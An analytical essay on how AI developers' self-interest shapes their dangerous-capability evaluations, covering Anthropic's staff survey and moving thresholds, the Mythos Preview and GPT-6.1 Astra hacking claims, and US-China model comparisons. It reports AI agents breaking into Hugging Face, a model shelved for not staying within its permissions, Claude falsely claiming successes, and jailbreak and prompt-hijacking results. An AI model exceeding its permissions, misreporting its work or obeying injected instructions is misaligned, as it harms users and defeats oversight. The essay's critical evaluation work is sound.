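Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 was better on several of these points. For most of its automated AI research tests, the company stated the passing score and estimated how long the equivalent work would take a person. It published the 427-fold result, which weakened its case for ruling out AI R&D-4, and called that case "more tenuous than for any previous model". It also compiled the danger scores of several versions of the model saved during training, so that the assessment would count a skill even if only one version had shown it.

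But the staff survey that decided the matter still had no threshold for failure set in advance, according to Anthropic. The company said it would "broadly expect" many staff, in most or all areas of its work, to say that a model above the danger threshold could replace an entry-level researcher. An executive who wanted to release the model could interpret that standard in the model's favour.

For some later models, Anthropic relied mainly on comparison with a more capable model. Anthropic (2026) placed Claude Sonnet 5 below the AI research threshold because it was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 similarly concluded that the model was no advance on the company's most capable one. The Frontier Model Forum accepts this method, which saves effort and makes sense for a weaker model. However, if Anthropic misjudged the stronger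 model, the mistake carries over to every model compared with it. The forum also warns that a new ability, such as operating a computer, may need separate tests even if the model scores lower on benchmarks.

### Sixteen people and one question

Anthropic surveyed 16 of its technical staff on whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted those five, but not the eleven, to clarify their views. It reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. Its published result was that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

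METR, which saw the questions and summaries of the follow-up, found that this was not quite right, because one of the five never directly answered the question again. Fifteen people gave the model less than a 50% chance, four of them only after Anthropic had contacted them again. METR expected Anthropic to correct the error in its own risk report.

Checking only the unwelcome answers can bias a survey even if nobody applies pressure. Suppose four of the 16 think the model could replace a researcher and 12 don't, and a fifth of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. On average, 5.6 people will say yes, 3.2 of them correctly. If the company re-asks only the people who said yes and corrects their misreadings, the average count falls to 3.2, below the true four, because nobody has checked the people who said no by mistake.

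But that cannot explain a fall from five to zero. Either all five had misunderstood the question, or some changed their minds or felt pressure to. Some evidence supports Anthropic's explanation, since several of the five had also said that the model probably could not handle week-long tasks even with human help. METR had no reason to think the follow-up had put strong pressure on anyone, but it had not seen the conversations.

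The question was a bigger problem, because its lowest answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Fifteen people who each thought the chance was 40% would have produced the same result as 15 who thought it was 1%, and a 40% chance would hardly justify calling the risk very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people write their own percentage.

The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Anthropic named the safety level in the survey's title and told staff at the start that their answers would be a main input to its decision on "ruling out" that level. The crucial question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". These cues are small, and METR rated them as minor problems, but people who work for a company about to release a model can easily tell which answer would be convenient.

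Anthropic also included people from general research and infrastructure in this survey, whereas earlier ones had focused on the heaviest users of its models. The company argued that heavy users might have work that is unusually easy to automate, though people with little experience of a model are also poor judges of it. Both points are reasonable. The median estimate in the new group was that Opus 4.6 raised their productivity by 100%, which Anthropic called more modest than earlier estimates.

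Mowshowitz was alarmed that Anthropic had gone ahead on the basis of a staff survey, although he thought the release was right and that other companies' systems were worse. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it relied on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field, rather than on the survey. Anthropic did not have the evidence from public use when it made the decision.

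The decision therefore seems to have been correct, and Anthropic had less to gain from it than it might seem. If the model had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic would have needed security measures that were already in place and a written case explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model would pursue goals of its own. Anthropic wrote a report to that standard anyway. Declaring the threshold crossed could still have brought unwelcome attention, but it would not have blocked the release. The survey shows how a company could reach a convenient answer, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic reached its answer because it was convenient.

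### Leading a quarter of the research

In September 2026 Anthropic published a figure that seems to support the opposite conclusion. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company rated its AI research work on a scale from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4 Claude "leads", meaning that it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at that level rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3, where Claude collaborates under close direction, or above. None was at AL5.

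The figure came out five days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that described "drastically faster" progress. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the essay called for government regulation and a broader slowdown. Yet in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released the same month, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. In July Anthropic had already judged that Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its researchers and engineers.

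These claims are compatible, because the share of work that AI leads is not the speed of the whole. A standard formula called Amdahl's law shows why. If a share $f$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster and the rest does not change, the overall speed-up is

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

With $f = 0.26$ and $s = 10$, the work overall goes only 1.3 times as fast. Even if Claude did its 26% instantly, the speed-up would be 1.35. Both figures assume that Anthropic's shares of the work reflect the time people would have taken and that the tasks are done one after another. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes the same effect at Anthropic, where human code review had become the bottleneck.

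The margin is not very large, though. If 26% of the work went ten times as fast, 10% did not change, and the remaining 64%, on which Claude collaborates, went 1.7 times as fast, the total pace would double. In February, half of the surveyed staff already estimated that Opus 4.6 at least doubled their own productivity. Those estimates may be too high, since METR has become sceptical of people's judgements about how much AI helps them after its experiments with programmers. Research also has to wait for computing power and for experiments to finish.

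The rise from under 1% to 26% may exaggerate how quickly Claude improved. If much of the work was just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement could have raised a large share of it to AL4. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) lists further problems that Anthropic acknowledges, including the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to judge work that AI has done.

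Each figure suits Anthropic's purpose in publishing it. The 26% figure helps the company advertise Claude's ability and argue for slowing the industry down, while the finding about pace keeps a new model below the threshold. That is a reason to look closely at both, but not proof that either is wrong. Amodei's phrase contains no number, so it conflicts with the system card only if he meant that progress had already at least doubled. Outsiders can't easily check, because Anthropic holds the records that could settle the question and, as its *When AI builds itself* points out, public benchmarks don't show how much AI is speeding up AI development.

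### Thresholds that move

A developer can also keep a model below a threshold by changing the threshold. In early February 2026 Anthropic wrote that models would quite probably be able to cross its AI R&D-4 threshold in the near future. Later that month it rewrote its safety policy. By July it was asking instead whether a model could substitute for its research scientists and engineers or had caused a "dramatic" acceleration in progress. Replacing the whole research staff is a much higher bar than replacing an entry-level researcher, which was the test for AI R&D-4. The acceleration criterion resembles AI R&D-5, the level above AI R&D-4.

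The new test has the advantage of covering the case METR worried about, in which AI speeds up research enormously while people remain in charge. It also replaces a question that Anthropic could no longer use benchmarks to answer. But a company with no stake in the result might have kept the old threshold as an early warning and added the new one.

The rewrite also removed Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stop alone, less careful ones will set the pace. By June, according to The Next Web, it was calling for a verifiable global mechanism for slowing or pausing development.

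OpenAI had added a related clause to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, which lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model prevent little harm if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere.

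That argument partly holds for weapons advice, since an attacker needs only one source. It is weaker for risks that arise inside the developer's own systems, such as a model escaping its controls, because a rival's carelessness does not make an escape less dangerous. If every developer adopted such a clause, the least careful one could loosen the rules for all of them. The developer that would benefit from looser rules also judges whether the conditions for loosening them have been met.

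### Decisions that cost the developer

Developers have also made decisions against their commercial interest. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against weapons misuse because it could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold. It applied the same caution to Opus 4.6 when it wrote the extra risk report, though this was a small burden. In September 2026 OpenAI declared that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's highest danger level for hacking.

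The most expensive decision concerned Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release to the public in October 2026. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was shelving the release because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions. This shows that OpenAI does not always find its models safe enough to sell.

But OpenAI's interest had changed by then. Its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, and Ghaffary reports that OpenAI had paused some training as a result. Another break-in by a newly released model could have harmed OpenAI more, through lawsuits, regulation and lost customers, than a delay would. The decision to shelve the model is good evidence that internal tests can stop a release, but not that they would have done so a year earlier. It also concerned the model's behaviour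 rather than its abilities. A company can observe misbehaviour directly, but if its testers don't find an ability, they may just not have looked hard enough.

### Telling weak testing from a hard question

A low danger score can mean that the model lacks the ability, that nobody knows how to test for it, or that the developer did not try very hard. One way to isolate the last explanation is to have the same outsiders test the model on both programming and weapons knowledge, then compare their results with the developer's. The developer's expertise should raise its scores above the outsiders' on both tests, while its interest should raise its programming score and lower its weapons score.

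Say that expertise is worth 3 points on either test and interest is worth 4 points in whichever direction suits the company. The developer's programming score will then be 7 points above the outsiders', and its weapons score 1 point below. Subtracting the second gap from the first removes the expertise:

$$(3+4)-(3-4)=8$$

The 8 points are the combined effect of the developer's interests on the two tests. If the weapons test were merely hard to run well, outsiders would struggle with it too, and the two gaps would be nearly equal. The method needs outsiders who put the same effort into both tests and can use a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous questions. On ordinary benchmarks, developers' scores have been close to outsiders' or somewhat higher. On the AI research tasks that METR and Anthropic both ran, Anthropic's score was less than half of METR's. These results fit the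 pattern that a developer's interests would produce, but one pair of scores that are not strictly comparable cannot establish it.

A developer could also publish how many prompts, attempts and working hours it spent on each danger test and on each test it uses in advertising. It could show how the danger score changed as it tried harder. The score is probably near the model's limit if the last ten improvements to the scaffold added nothing, but it is only a lower bound if the latest one more than doubled the result, as happened when Opus 4.6 optimised code.

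Results from many models could also help show whether developers choose their methods or cut-offs to stay below their thresholds. If they do, an unusual number of scores should fall just short of the thresholds and few just above, and this bunching should disappear where crossing a threshold would not burden the developer. Outsiders could look for this pattern only if developers fixed their cut-offs before testing and published the scores of every model they tested, including those they never released.

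## Developers' warnings about their own models: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

Declaring a model dangerous can force a developer to delay its release, which gives the developer a reason to understate danger. Critics also suspect developers of overstating it, because a model that sounds frightening also sounds powerful, which may attract customers and investors. Public fear may also lead governments to adopt rules that suit established companies.

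Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing in April 2026, after it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability. According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he called this "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to threatening people with a bomb and adding, "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the restricted release "a fantastic PR move". eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Signals Potential AI-Driven Shift in Cybersecurity* quotes Steven Swift, of the security firm Suzu Labs, as saying that Anthropic has "a reputation for exaggerating the capabilities of their models". The forum post *Against credulous AI hype* describes model releases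 across the industry as "advertising designed primarily to attract customers and investors".

Altman had his own interest, since Anthropic is one of OpenAI's main rivals. Within four months, OpenAI issued a similar warning about GPT-6 Astra.

### GPT-2 in 2019

The first dispute of this kind concerned GPT-2, a model that could write fairly coherent paragraphs. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. Some researchers accused the company of seeking publicity. OpenAI released larger and larger versions over the next nine months and published the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

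GPT-2 now looks harmless beside models that anyone can download. OpenAI's warning about it was more accurate as a forecast, since people now use AI for spam and impersonation. But OpenAI gave up almost nothing by issuing the warning, because it had no commercial product to delay.

### The espionage report of November 2025

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. It was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. Anthropic said Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work, with people making only four to six important decisions in each campaign.

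Security researchers complained that they could not check this. Anthropic did not name the victims or explain how it had measured Claude's share of the work. It also left out *indicators of compromise*, the traces, such as internet addresses and file signatures, that let other defenders look for the same attackers. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate freely available models out of existence. Meta published such models, so he had a stake too. Anthropic first announced that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

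Anthropic disclosed some unflattering details. Its own product had done the hacking, the attackers had fooled Claude by posing as security testers, and Claude had often claimed successes it had not achieved. A company interested only in advertising would probably have left these details out. They make it more believable that the attack took place, but they do not help anyone check the figure of 80 to 90%.

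### What Anthropic claimed for Mythos Preview

To hack a program, an attacker usually finds a *vulnerability*, a flaw in the code, and then builds an *exploit*, a working method of using the flaw to crash or take control of the program. A *zero-day* is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about.

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. They said it had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos Preview built 181 working exploits, while its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had built only two in several hundred attempts. The test left out the browser's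 sandbox, which keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer, so these exploits would not have been enough to attack an ordinary user.

Anthropic said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It gave access to a group of companies and software maintainers through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws before other developers released similar models.

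More than 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unfixed, so Anthropic withheld the details. The Air Force had also kept its list of suspected Soviet missile sites private in 1960, but Anthropic had a better reason, because criminals could have used the details. As partial proof, Anthropic published *hashes*, short codes computed from files describing some of its findings. If Anthropic later publishes a file, anyone can check that it matches its hash, which would show that Anthropic had the file in April. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a hash proves nothing about the file's contents, and that the file could even be empty.

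In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier criticised the published examples as selective, calling them "a highlight reel", and pointed out that nobody knew how often Mythos had flagged sound code as vulnerable. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* made the same objection to the model's 244-page system card.

### How many of the flaws were real

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 22 May, gave some of the missing figures. Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and had rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged 90.6% of these to be real, but rated only 62.4% high or critical.

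Software maintainers have been more sceptical about severity. About five months after the launch, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers may prefer lower ratings because these make their software look safer, and Garrity's employer, VulnCheck, sells data on vulnerabilities. But the May reviewers had also lowered many of the ratings, so Claude seems to exaggerate severity.

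Garrity also doubts the claim that nine in ten findings are real, because the ledger listed 202 as fixed and 247 as withdrawn or duplicates. That comparison is probably too harsh, because another 2,096 were still waiting for maintainers to fix them, and rejecting a bad report generally takes less time than repairing a real flaw. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, which Garrity could not reconcile with the ledger's 202.

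Anthropic's April claim of "thousands" holds even if half of the 6,202 flaws are discounted, since about 3,100 would remain. However, the number of flaws found depends on spending, and Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search. A large total therefore does not show that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws than earlier models.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

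Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, measured Mythos Preview's hacking ability directly. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, while the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

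AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer Mythos completed the attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Ten attempts are too few to show reliably which model is better. If the two were equally good, the newer Mythos would still lead by at least three completions about one time in eight. But the newer Mythos also completed a second simulated attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed that one.

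In February, AISI had estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above that trend. AISI could not tell whether they marked a lasting acceleration, partly because Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt.

The simulated networks were easier to attack than most real ones because they had no defenders and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore confirmed that Mythos Preview could take over a small, weakly defended network once someone had given it access, but did not establish that it could break into a well-defended one.

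### On trend overall, ahead in hacking

Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, urged people not to panic over Mythos's position on METR's graph of time horizons. According to ClawdBytes' *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), an automated summary of his post, he cited a comparison by the technology writer Ramez Naam that used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic had published Mythos's score on its own internal version of the index. When Naam converted that score to Epoch's public scale, which can only be done approximately, Mythos was on trend, in line with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

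Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) built a separate index from about 15 hacking benchmarks. On that index, the April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend (90% range: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (range: 1 to 5 months).

A model can be on trend overall but ahead in hacking, because an overall index dilutes a gain in one field. In a simple average where hacking counts for a tenth of the score, a seven-month lead in hacking would put the model only 0.7 months ahead overall. Epoch's formula is more complicated, but the effect is similar.

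A modest general improvement can also cause a large jump on long tasks. Suppose an attack has 32 steps and the model has the same chance $p$ of completing each one, with no second tries. Its chance of finishing is then

$$p^{32}$$

A model that is 93% reliable at each step finishes 10% of attempts. At 96.3% it finishes 30%, and at 98.4% it finishes 60%. Such large effects from small gains in reliability would fit the claim by Carlini and colleagues that Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to hack, and that the ability came from general gains in programming and reasoning.

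Epoch's index is not completely independent of Anthropic. Much of Mythos's lead came from four tests, and Anthropic had created one of them and supported the development of two others, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Only the fourth, AISI's simulated attacks, had no such connection. Still, OpenAI later used ExploitBench for Astra, so that test can hardly suit only Anthropic.

### Finding the same flaws with other models

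The security company AISLE tested whether Mythos's published discoveries required such an advanced model. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes giving eight small, cheap models the function that contained a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight found it. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one of the eight worked out the whole problem.

The models had a great advantage because AISLE had already picked out the relevant code. Most also raised false alarms. When AISLE showed six models the corrected FreeBSD function three times each, 12 of the 18 answers still reported a flaw. At that rate, scanning 9,000 sound functions would produce 6,000 false alarms. Fort acknowledges the problem and argues that a good system around the model can filter out false alarms. AISLE sells such a system. AISLE's *System Over Model* later claimed that small models had found the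 FreeBSD flaw while scanning a whole codebase without being told where to look.

Vidoc Security, another security company, tested two larger models that anyone could buy. Its *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* reports that Opus 4.6 found the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws in all three attempts at each. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw in every attempt but never found the OpenBSD one. Neither model fully reproduced the flaws that Mythos had found in the video software FFmpeg or the encryption library wolfSSL. Vidoc had chosen the files knowing that they contained flaws, which made the search much easier than Mythos's had been.

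These results support Schneier's view that other models can also find serious flaws. So does Mythos's result on curl, a widely used data-transfer program that other AI tools had already checked. Mythos reported five vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, confirmed one, which was of low severity, and saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than the earlier tools.

But none of this reproduces Mythos's most impressive work, building exploits. The full FreeBSD attack needed more data than the flaw let through at once, so Mythos split it across 15 requests. When Fort described the size limit to the small models, none suggested this, although some proposed other methods that nobody tested. Vidoc did not attempt the full exploit. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that the ability to build exploits was what had worried Anthropic's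 researchers most. Epoch concluded that Mythos was a clear advance in building exploits, but that its advantage in finding flaws was uncertain.

### What OpenAI claimed for Astra

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical", the company's highest danger level for hacking. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a Critical model as one that can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from only a general instruction.

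On 1 September, OpenAI declared in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench. Because it might have seen the vulnerabilities in that benchmark during training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent ones in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and used two zero-days it had found during the testing. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

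These are serious abilities if OpenAI described them correctly, but the evidence it published does not meet its own definition, which requires "many" well-protected systems. OpenAI described attacks on one browser and one operating system. It may have had more evidence than it published. The announcement named no outside organisation that had confirmed the rating.

OpenAI at first limited Astra's advanced hacking features to a small group of testers. In the same announcement, it called Astra its "most aligned model to date", meaning the most likely to stay within its instructions. A model that is both dangerously capable and unusually obedient is attractive to customers, so this warning about Astra's abilities could also help sell it.

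### What the warnings cost

A warning is better evidence of danger if a developer with a harmless model could not afford to give it. Let $B$ be what the developer gains from a warning, such as publicity or favourable rules. Let $C$ be what it loses through delayed sales, extra safeguards and, if outsiders catch it exaggerating, its reputation. Let $H$ be the loss it should expect from releasing the model without a warning or restrictions. Warning pays if

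$$B + H > C$$

For a harmless model, $H$ is close to zero, so warning pays only if $B$ exceeds $C$. A warning is therefore convincing when $C$ is larger than $B$ but smaller than $B + H$. Suppose publicity is worth $50 million, restricting the model costs $200 million, and an unrestricted release of a dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing a $3 billion loss. A developer then gains $150 million by warning if the danger is real, and loses $150 million if it invented the danger.

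| Warning | What it cost | What it may have earned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Almost no revenue | Publicity |
| Espionage report, 2025 | Embarrassment over misuse of Claude | Publicity and support for regulation |
| Mythos Preview, 2026 | About nine weeks of general sales, and up to $100 million in credits | Publicity, about 50 partners and demand for security products |
| Astra, 2026 | Up to four weeks' delay, and safeguards that interrupt customers | Publicity and interest from security teams |

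Mythos Preview is the best candidate for a costly warning, but nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the net cost to the company. The nine weeks run from the April announcement to June, when Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version that does not answer questions about security. Anthropic's lost sales depend on how much customers would have paid and whether it had enough computing power to serve them. If Anthropic normally charges more than its computing costs, the credits also cost it less than their face value. Meanwhile, Anthropic had begun selling companies Claude Security, a tool that finds and fixes flaws, so Altman's remark about a bomb shelter had some basis. But Claude Security ran on a public model, and Anthropic could have sold it without withholding Mythos.

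Astra's delay was probably shorter. OpenAI reached its first conclusion on 6 August and launched the model on 3 September, so the finding cannot have delayed the launch by more than four weeks. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the July break-in at Hugging Face as a separate reason for slowing down, so some of this disruption would probably have happened without the warning. The safeguards are a more lasting burden. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), they can mistakenly block legitimate work, even work unrelated to security.

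A warning that goes against a developer's interests shows at most that the developer believes it, and a sincere developer can still be wrong. Outside tests therefore matter more, and they support the warning about Mythos Preview better than the one about Astra. AISI confirmed that the model could carry out long attacks on undefended networks, and Epoch's analysis supports the claimed leap in its ability to build exploits. The claim that it found thousands of serious flaws is plausible, though Claude overrated many of them. Astra's Critical rating rests on OpenAI's own account. Outsiders will be able to check at least a small part of that account if V8's maintainers publish the two zero-days that OpenAI says Astra found.

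## Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones

Companies and governments disagree about how far Chinese AI models trail American ones, much as the American armed services disagreed about Soviet missiles. Estimates from 2025 and 2026 range from less than a month to a year and a half. Assessors usually test a Chinese model, find the American model that performed about as well, and count the months between their release dates. Assessors can examine rival systems far more closely than missile analysts could, because most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them.

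### Who gains from a wide or narrow gap

An American developer has a reason to say that China is close behind when it wants export controls on chips, government support or lighter regulation, and a reason to claim a wide lead when it is selling its product. Nvidia, which makes the leading AI chips, wants to sell more of them in China. It could argue either that China has nearly caught up, so export controls have failed, or that China is so far behind that selling it chips is safe. Chinese developers want customers and investors to believe they have caught up.

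The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, tests Chinese models for the American government. The department promotes American industry, so a wide gap serves its interests. Two other assessors have less at stake. Epoch AI sells no models, though OpenAI commissioned its FrontierMath benchmark. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has no interest in showing an American lead, but its warnings about AI hacking sound more urgent if models that anyone can download are close to the best.

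In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) quoted an unnamed American AI executive as saying that some in the industry had claimed an 18-month lead, but that it was really "closer to three months". Because neither the executive nor the people who claimed the longer lead are named, we can't tell whose interests either figure served, or whether any company gave one figure to customers and the other to officials. Both figures fall outside the range measured by Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index shows Chinese models trailing by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven.

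### CAISI's first evaluation of DeepSeek

President Trump's AI Action Plan required CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced the results for the Chinese company DeepSeek on 30 September 2025. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that it had built privately with universities and other federal agencies.

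That December, CAISI published scores for eight of the performance tests alongside its evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking. The scores are the percentage of tasks each model solved.

| Test | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 36.7 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 40.0 | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 54.8 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 |
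| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.0 | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 82.2 | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 |
| GPQA (science) | 79.3 | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 86.2 | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 77.6 | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 |

DeepSeek's best model was at least 30 points behind the best American one in hacking, but only about one point behind on MMLU-Pro. It beat Opus 4 in science and on both mathematics tests. It also beat gpt-oss, the only downloadable American model in the comparison, on everything except hacking.

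NIST also announced that DeepSeek's models cost more than comparable American ones. That claim depended on a single American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5 mini. That model cost 35% less on average for similar performance.

The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In simulated attacks, agents built on its most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. With a common *jailbreak*, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, the same model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

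Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, said the report made clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". That fairly describes the hacking scores but not the knowledge scores. The evaluation itself was more careful, with a disclaimer, quoted by MeriTalk, that including a model did not "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general". The department's interest is therefore clearer in its summary than in CAISI's measurements. Congressman Darin LaHood told Axios that he hoped the report would win support for a bill banning DeepSeek from government devices. The report could serve that purpose by making DeepSeek look dangerous, however capable the model was.

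### The critics' case

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". He makes uncensored open models, so rules against such models could hurt him. He complained that outsiders could not reproduce the private benchmarks, that CAISI had looked for Chinese bias but not American bias, and that it had not compared DeepSeek with other open models.

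The last complaint is wrong, because CAISI included gpt-oss, although one such model can't represent them all. The complaint about bias is fair. Keeping benchmarks private prevents outsiders from checking the questions, but it also prevents developers from training on them. Hartford also argued that DeepSeek's models were easy to jailbreak because the company had spent less on safety training. That may be true, but it would explain CAISI's finding rather than refute it.

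CAISI's later work is better evidence about its neutrality, because it includes two results that an agency seeking only to make Chinese models look bad would be unlikely to publish. In May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. In July it found that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

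CAISI's choice of comparison still affected its cost result. It compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, which it chose by ruling out American models that were much weaker or much more expensive per token. V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* instead compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, which had similar hacking ability. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task, about 45 times V4 Pro's $0.28. CAISI's comparison suits a buyer who wants the cheapest adequate model, but it also matched V4 Pro against the American model that was most competitive on price.

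### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind or eight

CAISI (2026) found DeepSeek's V4 Pro level with GPT-5 and about eight months behind the American frontier. According to DeepSeek's own data, the model was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

CAISI seems to have run the model fairly. It used its own cloud servers and the settings DeepSeek recommended, including maximum reasoning. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond, so a badly configured test is unlikely to explain the gap.

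To combine the results, CAISI used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If model $i$ has capability $\theta_i$ and task $j$ has difficulty $\delta_j$, the chance of success is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\delta_j)}}$$

CAISI then rescaled the capabilities so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time.

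The comparison with Opus 4.6 shows which benchmarks produced the eight-month gap. V4 Pro led by an average of 0.7 points on six of the nine, which cover mathematics, science and ordinary software repairs. It trailed by an average of 16 points on the other three: a hacking test, the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language.

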